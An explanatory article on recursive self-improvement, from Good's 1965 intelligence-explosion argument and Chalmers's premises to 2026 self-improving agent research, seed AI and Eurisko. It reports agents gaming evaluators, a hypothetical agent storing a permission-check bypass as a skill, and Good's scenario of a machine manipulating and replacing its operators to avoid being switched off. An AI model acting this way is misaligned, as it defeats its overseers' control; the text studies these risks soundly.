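# Bounded recursive self-improvement: the intelligence-explosion argument and restricted self-modification

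## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds an improved successor, and the improved version then makes the next improvement. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in ability. Systems that do some of this now exist, and nearly all of them are limited to bounded self-improvement. Designers restrict which parts the system can change, and each change is kept or rejected based on a proof, a test or a person's judgment.

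Researchers and companies disagree about how broadly to define "recursive self-improvement". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that some writers use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated that improvement. The Los Angeles Times, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported a similar range of definitions among the leading AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits the term in *When AI builds itself* (2026) to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that AI has not reached that point.

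*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback can run through a research organisation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, just as well as through the single self-rewriting program that people usually picture. The test is whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It applies to a lone program or a whole company, regardless of how much of the work people still do.

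### What "its own code" consists of

A conventional program is its source code, so a program that edits its source code edits itself. Present-day AI systems are harder to define, because most of their ability does not come from anything a programmer wrote. The central part is a language model, a neural network that produces text and whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. The scaffold, often called a "harness", is the ordinary code around the model that turns it into an agent able to pursue a goal over many steps. It includes the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, its memory, and the control loop that connects them. Two more parts usually lie outside the running system. These are the training code, which produced the weights, and the evaluator, which measures whether a change is an improvement and can be something such as a test suite or a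 human judge.

Changing the weights means training the model further. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, SEAL, in which the model writes its own training material and then trains on it. The updated model's score on a task serves as the reward for writing better material next time. GEPA, another method in the survey, changes only the scaffold. It reads the records of earlier runs, proposes new wording for the system's instructions, and tests it before keeping it.

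Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small public example of a change to training code. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a coding agent the program that trains a miniature language model and let it rewrite that program overnight, keeping the edits that made the model better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a change to the evaluator, in which research agents revise the scoring guides they use to judge their own reports. Unlike the other kinds of change, this one alters what counts as better, so a rising score afterwards may mean only that the scoring has become more lenient.

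### Four activities under one name

People speak of AI "improving itself" both when a model corrects a paragraph and when a company uses one model to develop another. The phrase is used for at least four activities, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

The most modest form of self-improvement is revising an answer. A model drafts, criticises the draft and rewrites it, but the improvement is lost when the task ends. Even within the task, the gains depend on some outside check. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that put models from three providers through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside information. The amount of new content fell by 55% over the rounds, so the models were mostly rephrasing. A single verification step in the third round was enough to get them producing new content again.

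Changes to an agent's scaffold persist, so an agent that stores a useful procedure can use it again next week. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changing the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining. But stored procedures don't always help. Chen and colleagues report that, on the SkillsBench benchmark, procedures written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while procedures written by language models brought no measurable gain. Persistence also changes the consequences of a mistake. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it, and applies it in later work, where a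 future model may learn it from the records.

Retraining the weights is slower than editing the scaffold, but Ren and colleagues consider it more stable because the gain becomes part of the model and carries over to many tasks. Designers can combine the two. The system in *SIA* (2026) edits its scaffold until the edits converge, then retrains its weights.

The fourth activity is research that produces a successor, which may leave the system doing the research unchanged. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system to which people can delegate a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* (2026), reported that OpenAI had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model, with people involved, in the later training of a smaller model called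 Luna. This is AI working on AI, but it is not yet a loop, because Luna is a lesser model than Sol. In a loop, the system produced by one round of research would do the next round, and do it better. Anthropic's use of Claude to build Claude comes closer to that.

### Two senses of "bounded"

The word "bounded" has had two meanings almost from the start. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe a control system designed to keep improving after it left the laboratory, "within the boundaries imposed by its designers". The system was never to be allowed to rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the management of its motivations, because it might then escape its constraints. In the same passage, they also call the system bounded because processor time, memory and knowledge are always limited. Nobody chooses these resource limits, and they bear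 on whether growth levels off.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a 1% rise in the level of the technology speeds up further improvement when outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, stay constant. If the speed rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls and progress gradually fades. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is steadily exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, progress keeps accelerating even though nobody adds researchers or computers. Restrictions set by the designers affect the outcome only if they weaken one of the links between better technology and faster improvement.

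Neither kind of bound guarantees the other. In one future that Anthropic sketches, people still set the research directions and judge the results while AI does most of the remaining work, and efficiency gains keep compounding. That process is restricted by design but does not level off. In another of its scenarios, progress follows an S-curve and flattens without any rule imposed by designers, perhaps because chips and electricity run short or because good research judgment does not come from more data and computing power.

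Unrestricted loops can even make a system worse. Chen and colleagues describe programming training runs in which the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although a machine could check every answer. They also report a theoretical argument that a model training on its own output will degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. A developer who wants slow growth therefore cannot count on narrow permissions to ensure it, and expecting slow growth is no reason to think the system is under control.

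### The survey of 1,250 papers

The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues is the broadest review of this work so far. It covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, three quarters of them posted in 2026. Its central distinction is between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, so that no fixed external standard remains.

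The distinction is a good one, but the survey also describes bounded self-refinement as "convergent". This uses "bounded" both for a restriction, the fixed evaluator, and for a prediction that growth will converge. By the survey's own account, a system that sets itself theorems and proves them can continue indefinitely without accepting a false improvement, even though the program that checks its proofs never changes. Such a system might still stall, but the fixed checker would not be the cause.

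A second classification concerns people. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of human involvement:

- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews each change. If no change takes effect until that person approves it, the process is human-gated.
- **Human on the loop:** an automatic signal, such as a test result, judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
- **Closed loop:** the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements, and no person reviews them.

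They find that nearly all the published work is bounded self-refinement with a human on the loop. They give no count, and the category is broad because its definition doesn't specify how often or how closely people must look. It covers an operator who reads a log each morning as well as one who checks a finished system after a month. The case they consider closest to a fully closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, which ran all the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep, with no person in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. People had still set its objective and the range of options it could search.

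Chen and colleagues call their collection a sample, not a census. One person did the classification and corrections with the help of keyword rules. Their more serious caveat is that they can see the leading laboratories' practice only through what those laboratories publish, and the most advanced work is likely to be done there. The survey is good evidence that published research keeps a person involved to some degree, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies.

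### Four questions to ask of any self-improving system

Zhou and colleagues write one round of self-improvement as a short formula:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*A*ₜ, *F*(*P*(*A*ₜ)))

*A*ₜ is the system in round *t*. *P* constructs a changed version, *F* tests that version and attaches the feedback, and *R* compares the result with the current system and selects what goes into the next round. The formula applies equally to a prompt that rewords itself and to a laboratory that trains a new model, so it is of little use for judging risk without further details. The answers to four questions provide most of those details.

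1. What may the system change? The answer is its scope.
2. Who or what accepts a change? This is the acceptance gate, and it can be a proof, a test score or a person.
3. Does an accepted change make the next improvement easier?
4. What limits the pace?

Karpathy's overnight experiment is small enough that we can answer all four questions about it. Its scope is a single file, which holds the miniature model's design and training procedure. The data preparation and evaluation are in another file that the agent must not change. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which reused the set-up, explicitly barred its agent from changing the evaluation function, the time budget or the data, and from adding new software packages. Without such a rule, the agent could most easily raise its score by editing the evaluation.

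An edit is kept only if it lowers the miniature model's error in predicting text that it did not train on. This test takes few resources and can run unattended, but the error can fall without the edit serving the experimenter's goal. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent that makes hundreds of consecutive decisions unsupervised pursues the intended goal or the literal one.

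The answer to the third question is no. The agent's edits improve the miniature model, but that model plays no part in writing the next edit, so the agent's programming ability does not improve overnight. Each attempt does start from better code, but if anything this leaves fewer improvements to find. When *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) ran a version of this loop on a smaller graphics processor, a single agent made moderate progress at first and then quickly reached a plateau.

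This third question separates ordinary optimisation from the process Good had in mind. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats it as the defining one and counts a system as recursive if a change it keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. His lowest level is code that modifies itself without getting better, as some computer viruses do. The next is weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve, and according to the same paper no deployed system has convincingly shown it. Higher scores on ordinary tasks can neither establish nor rule it out, so the evidence has to be that the changed system is better at finding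 further improvements than the old one was.

The pace of Karpathy's loop depends mostly on the fixed length of its training runs. Each run takes five minutes, so the agent can do about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred in a night, however fast it thinks. Larger efforts face similar but more expensive limits. Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs as human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. Any of these can become the bottleneck if more of the others cannot make up for a shortage of it. The acceptance gate can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic expects that human review will set the speed of AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company in that position has a commercial reason to loosen the gate.

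## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat describes him as Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the war and says the two discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess players there. Good returned to the subject in two talks, one at a Los Angeles conference in October 1962 and one to a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He turned them into a monograph, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

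Most of the monograph is about the brain. Good adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how groups of neurons store and recall meanings, because he thought this would help engineers build a large artificial neural network. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning and one sentence in the conclusions.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

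People who quote this passage often omit the monograph's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. They also often omit the end of the sentence about the last invention, where he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers ended his quotation just before this condition. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted Good in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

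Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to his claim that people could stop inventing. He expected the explosion to follow from the machine's abilities whether or not it was docile. He also expected the machine to tell people how to control it, which would leave them dependent on the machine they were trying to control.

Good wrote about machines that design better machines. The idea of a program that edits its own source code came later, in proposals for seed AI. Good came closest to self-modification when he answered a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design its replacement because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The monograph gives neither a speed nor a number of rounds for the explosion.

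Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. The failed prediction counts against his estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it is little evidence about what would happen once the machine existed, which people still dispute. His prediction about the method was better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment, though he also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect its neurons.

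### Earlier versions and a change of mind

Others expected something similar before Good, and Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) collects their early statements. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size for automata that build other automata. Below that size, each would produce only simpler ones, but above it the process could become "explosive", with machines producing others more complex than themselves. In 1951 Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He had in mind machines that learn, and did not mention machines designing their successors in this remark.

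Both ideas appear in a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He said that once a good enough machine exists, people can have it design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, in his view, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

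Good is more definite about speed in the lecture than in the monograph. He suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it was close to some critical size. If so, there would be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen that interval and give people a chance to adapt. This is an early case of recommending a line of AI research because it would slow the transition.

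In the same lecture, Good distinguished ordinary learning, in which a system improves its procedure for reaching a goal, from "learning of type II", in which it improves its procedure for improving procedures. This is almost the same as asking whether a change makes a system better at improving itself. But Good used the distinction to speculate about the layers of the cerebral cortex, and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion he discussed a few pages later.

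*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes people starting the process by educating the machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

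Good became more pessimistic late in life. When he received a computing award in 1998, he submitted a short autobiography written in the third person, which his former assistant later gave to Barrat. In it, Good recalled his opening sentence about human survival and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

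Barrat's description of this as a U-turn seems too strong, because Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958 and was calling for an association to discuss safeguards in 1970. He did change his mind about which outcome was likelier. But in the note he does not withdraw the argument that better machines would design even better ones, and if anything, the fear of a takeover depends on that argument.

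### The argument as numbered premises

Good got from his definition to his conclusion in two sentences, and he left several assumptions unstated. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set them out so that a critic would have to say which one fails. Slightly simplified, and in terms closer to Good's, the argument is this:

1. People will build a machine that is better than any person at designing intelligent machines.
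2. That machine will be able to design one more intelligent than itself. People were able to design it, and it is a better designer than they are.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design intelligence, so the improvements do not shrink from one generation to the next. Good never stated this premise.
4. Each generation that can build a better successor does build it.
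5. Enough steps of this kind add up to intelligence far beyond the human level.

It follows that there will be machines far more intelligent than any person.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He adds that the method must be extendible, meaning that people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Good had discussed a joke by the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that for double the money one could probably have an ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers's point about extendibility is a better reply, because a learning algorithm can be improved after it has produced a human-level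 system, while human reproduction offers no obvious way to go on to something better.

The second premise has a gap, though it seems true by definition. Good compared his machine with "any man", but no single person designs a computer, so a machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than the industry that built it. The natural reply is that whoever can build one such machine can build many and have them work together. Good had pointed out in 1962 that machines in close communication could act as a single machine. This reply works if copies are cheap, but Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive.

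### The unstated premise

Chalmers calls the third premise the "proportionality thesis" and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. He also gives a version that doesn't refer to intelligence, which some researchers doubt is a single measurable thing. This version applies to any ability, such as programming skill, if having more of it makes a system better at building systems that have it.

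Let *G*(*x*) be the amount of this ability that system *x* has, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest amount that *x* can give to a system it builds. The thesis is that whenever system *a* has more of the ability than system *b*,

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*)

So a system with 10% more ability can build systems with at least 10% more ability. Suppose people build a first machine with δ times their own ability, where δ is greater than 1. By the thesis, the best system this machine can build is at least δ times as able as the best that people can build. The best that people can build is at least as able as the machine, since they built it. The machine can therefore build a successor at least δ times as able as itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so after *n* generations ability is at least δⁿ times ours. If each generation improves by 10%, 49 generations are enough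 for a hundredfold increase.

Without the thesis, ability can level off. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The series never ends, and every machine in it is better than the one that designed it, but ability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Good's observation that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is true with or without the thesis, so it cannot by itself support his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

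The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that if it works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. The scale therefore has to match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent", but there is no agreed scale for systems above the human level.

Chalmers still thinks the thesis is plausible. His main example is that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can be the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. This shows that small differences sometimes matter a great deal, but it concerns a single step that relied on other people's mathematics, and the argument needs gains that hold up over many successive steps. Chalmers also argues that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that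 people can build, over perhaps a hundred generations, rather than for all possible systems or to infinity.

Critics took little notice of the thesis at first. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis.

### Thorstad's objection: the growth assumptions lack support

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This is stronger than Good's 1965 claim because it specifies how much more intelligent the systems will become and, roughly, how quickly. Thorstad argues that such a claim needs strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended a similar claim in 2014, has provided it.

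Thorstad's reasons for expecting slower growth come mostly from the history of ordinary technology. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, now takes many times the research effort it took in the early 1970s. A process with several necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part. Physical limits on energy and component size eventually matter too. He also argues that growth in computing power overstates growth in intelligence. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady gains in playing strength.

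The chess example is less damaging than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress in chess has been slow or fast depends on whether we care about ratings or odds, and the example gives no reason to prefer either.

The objection that discoveries get harder is more serious. The best reply is that human researchers have faced this problem with a workforce that grows slowly and does not get smarter. In Good's scenario, each discovery improves the researchers and may also make them cheaper to run in large numbers. Progress then need not slow as discoveries get harder, as long as research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. Which grows faster is an empirical question that growth models make precise. The historical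 record alone can't answer it, because all the researchers in it were human.

Chalmers had already conceded that physical limits must eventually stop growth in intelligence, but he saw little reason to think that human brains are near those limits. It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached them. A distant limit rules out infinite intelligence but leaves Good's conclusion possible.

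Thorstad therefore has a good case about the burden of proof. He has not shown that gains must shrink, but he doesn't need to. Anyone who calls an explosion unquestionable, or even likely, has to give a reason to expect each gain to produce another of similar size, and an anecdote about Turing is weak support for that.

### Chollet's objection: intelligence depends on its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces its main points. Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment, not the brain, limits human intelligence at present, and most of what we call human intelligence is stored outside any brain, in civilisation. He noted that most people with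 exceptionally high IQs have fairly ordinary careers, which would be unexpected if brainpower alone produced breakthroughs.

In the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls recursive improvement "absolutely a real thing". He denies that it usually leads to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation. When one part gets better, another part becomes the bottleneck. His example is science, which feeds its results back into its methods and tools but, in his view, does not progress exponentially.

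If he is right, the proportionality thesis fails. A machine with a 10% better mind and the same laboratory would not design 10% better machines, or at least not for many generations. His point about civilisation also further weakens the second premise, because the first ultraintelligent machine would be competing with the accumulated work of a whole society.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of the intelligence-explosion argument, replied within two weeks in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence gives its possessors almost supernatural power over their environment. Yudkowsky answered that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. Humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet, but only humans built the civilisation that Chollet emphasises. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently different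 mind can change its surroundings, including those that were holding it back.

Yudkowsky also mentioned that programs for the board game Go had recently improved very fast without any seed AI. This is weaker evidence than the chimpanzee, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won, so its environment is never the bottleneck. Research done inside a computer, such as writing software or proving theorems, is partly like that, but building a chip factory is not. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger for some kinds of research than for others, and an explosion in programming ability might go a long way before it ran into the bottlenecks he describes.

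His objection also bears more on speed than on the final outcome. A machine that has to wait for a factory may still design a better one. Good expected his machine to need expensive equipment, including a large conventional computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system. If each bottleneck takes years to remove, machines could still far surpass human intelligence, but too slowly for the process to be called an explosion.

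### What a human veto would remove

Good's process would be human-gated if a person had to approve each design before a machine could build its successor. This requirement would remove the fourth premise, that each generation able to build a better successor does so. Chalmers calls anything that stops a system from using such an ability a "defeater", and his examples include disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention. He considers motivational defeaters, which include a deliberate decision to prevent the next step, the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

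A veto would not affect the other premises. The machine could still design something better than itself, and gains in intelligence would still bring gains in design ability, if they ever did. Rejecting one design does not make the next one less capable. The veto protects people only as long as they keep using it, whereas nobody has to enforce the limits that Thorstad and Chollet describe. If a reviewer approves every design, the fourth premise remains true and the review only adds a delay.

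A veto that covers new designs but not additional hardware would miss the one form of self-improvement that Good described, in which a machine acquires more equipment and needs no new design. In 1962 he had written of "permitting" a machine to improve itself by becoming larger, which implies that someone gives permission, but the 1965 version no longer mentions permission.

Reviewers must also be able to judge what they are approving. If the machine is a much better designer than they are, they may depend on its own explanation of the design, and their veto then works only if the machine meets Good's condition of docility. Good described a related danger in a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch, and Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, choose older men who were not worried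 about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

Finally, the veto has to cover everyone who could build the next machine. Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He reports a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the American government might try it. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built the machine first.

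## Yudkowsky's seed AI: a program that rewrites its own source code

In Good's argument, one machine designs another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at the institute now called MIRI, proposed in the late 1990s that a single program could redesign itself. Yudkowsky (1998) called such a program a "seed AI" in a half-finished draft, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It makes itself more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the program either reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology.

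Good's explosion begins with a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual task. A seed AI can begin far below that level, so people have to do most of the early work. Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) sets modest first goals for the design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The parts should first work separately, then produce a single thought together, with the programmers planning every step in advance. In a message of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into making the program friendly.

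*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper that became a book chapter in 2007, described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". A program with hardly any intelligence would have hardly any to use in improving itself.

### How the program would take over its own development

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI can at first do no more to its code than an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what it computes. Later it understands a few of its own components and improves them, using simple measures that the programmers supply, such as how quickly its memory finds a concept. It then does a good part of the work, but only the programmers have ideas that open up new kinds of improvement. In the last stage he lists, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers,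 but less well.

Yudkowsky left the later stages off the list, remarking that AI researchers treated the subject as taboo, but he went on to describe them. At any time, the program can find a limited number of ways to improve itself. If making them all leaves it intelligent enough to find new ones, it no longer needs the programmers. Yudkowsky compared this to climbing a ladder on which each rung gives a view of the next. He admitted that nobody knew how intelligent a program would have to be to keep improving without help, or how fast it would improve.

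Access to source code mattered to Yudkowsky because people have never been able to edit their own neurons. Science and writing changed what people know and how they investigate, but the human brain has stayed much the same for some fifty thousand years. A program's designers can inspect and alter any part of it, record every step it takes, and move it to a larger computer. If the program is itself one of the designers, it can do all of this to itself.

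Yudkowsky also thought that people are poor programmers. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work out a picture pixel by pixel. An AI with a sense for code as built-in as human sight might overtake people at programming long before it matched them at anything else. A seed AI improves all its other skills by programming, so an early lead there would matter more than a lead in chess.

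### Improving the improver

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary learning using the example of an engineer designing a bridge. Evolution built the engineer's brain, whose circuitry does the thinking. Thinking guided by the scientific method has produced knowledge of gravity and steel, which the engineer uses to design the bridge. Learning adds to the knowledge, and sometimes to the method, but does not change the circuitry.

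Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can replace it with the new one. It then has a better memory for every later task, including improving memory algorithms further.

Yudkowsky had called this "strong" self-improvement in 2002. In weak self-improvement, an unchanging process works on a growing store of material, as human brains do with culture. The store can grow faster and faster because knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get. Yampolskiy (2015) used the same two terms for a similar distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

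In the 2008 post Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with a bond. If the bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the interest, the total received after three years is $30. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the payments themselves grow. With *m* as the rate of return, the two cases are:

- Interest spent: *y* = *m*·*t*
- Interest reinvested: d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, which gives *y* = *e*ᵐᵗ if *y* starts at 1

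He did not think anyone could predict a real AI by solving such equations. He argued that past trends were a poor guide to the future because it would contain a feedback loop that the past did not.

People had already produced exponential, or slightly faster, growth in technology with unchanging brains. So once technology improved the brains as well, Yudkowsky expected progress either to stop almost at once or to explode. Growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely.

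This is the weakest step in the argument. Adding a loop increases the growth rate if everything else stays the same, but Thorstad's point that discoveries get harder also applies here. Yudkowsky's evidence to the contrary came mainly from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and evolution did not need vastly more time for each step towards it. That is some reason to think that better minds did not get steadily harder to find up to the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about the range above, where a seed AI would have to search. Yudkowsky conceded that intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. Economists have since turned the question into a formal condition for acceleration.

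### The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, approached the same question by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits each split causes is called *k*. For a self-improving program, *k* is the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

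If *k* stays below 1, one improvement leads to a limited total:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described an optimising compiler that people run on its own code. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and that it can use the extra speed to look for further savings. The second round brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Here *k* is 0.2, so the improvements soon become negligible and the total never exceeds 25%.

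Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in small steps. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After one more step of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down. *k* was then 1.0006. At 0.9994, only slightly lower, the reaction would have died away. An observer who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the radiation to level off again.

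How fast a reaction grows also depends on how long each round takes. About 0.6% of the pile's neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of by-products. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, so the pile could grow only as fast as these late neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky points out that if the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory resembles the slow pile. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the fast case, in which an AI can improve itself by rewriting software or renting more computers.

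He described two other possible outcomes. If ten times the thinking brings only a small fixed gain, *k* is below 1 and self-improvement dies out. An AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might then be possible to build but not worth the money. If *k* is only slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which might eventually double in size every one to twelve months. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

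Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy, and the comparison does fail in an important respect. Neutrons are interchangeable, but a program cannot make the same improvement twice, so its *k* can change and might start above 1 and fall below it when the easy changes run out. An AI may also work to raise its own *k*, and nothing in the pile corresponds to this. Fermi could calculate in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining at the 57th layer because he understood neutrons. Nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence, so the comparison clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it.

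### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already tried part of this with Eurisko, a program he built in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Lenat stored each heuristic in the same form as the concepts it worked on, with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how useful it had been, so one heuristic could examine and alter another, or alter itself. Heuristics that led to useful results received higher scores, and the program relied more on those with high scores.

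According to Yudkowsky, Eurisko changed the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Most of the conceptual work had gone into finding a way to write heuristics that could usefully change one another without constantly breaking. A random edit to ordinary code nearly always produces something that does not run.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had Eurisko simulate battles between possible fleets and change the designs. In 1981 it produced a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships. Experienced players thought the fleet absurd, but Lenat won the tournament with it. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again. They then said they would stop holding the tournament if he entered a third time, and he withdrew.

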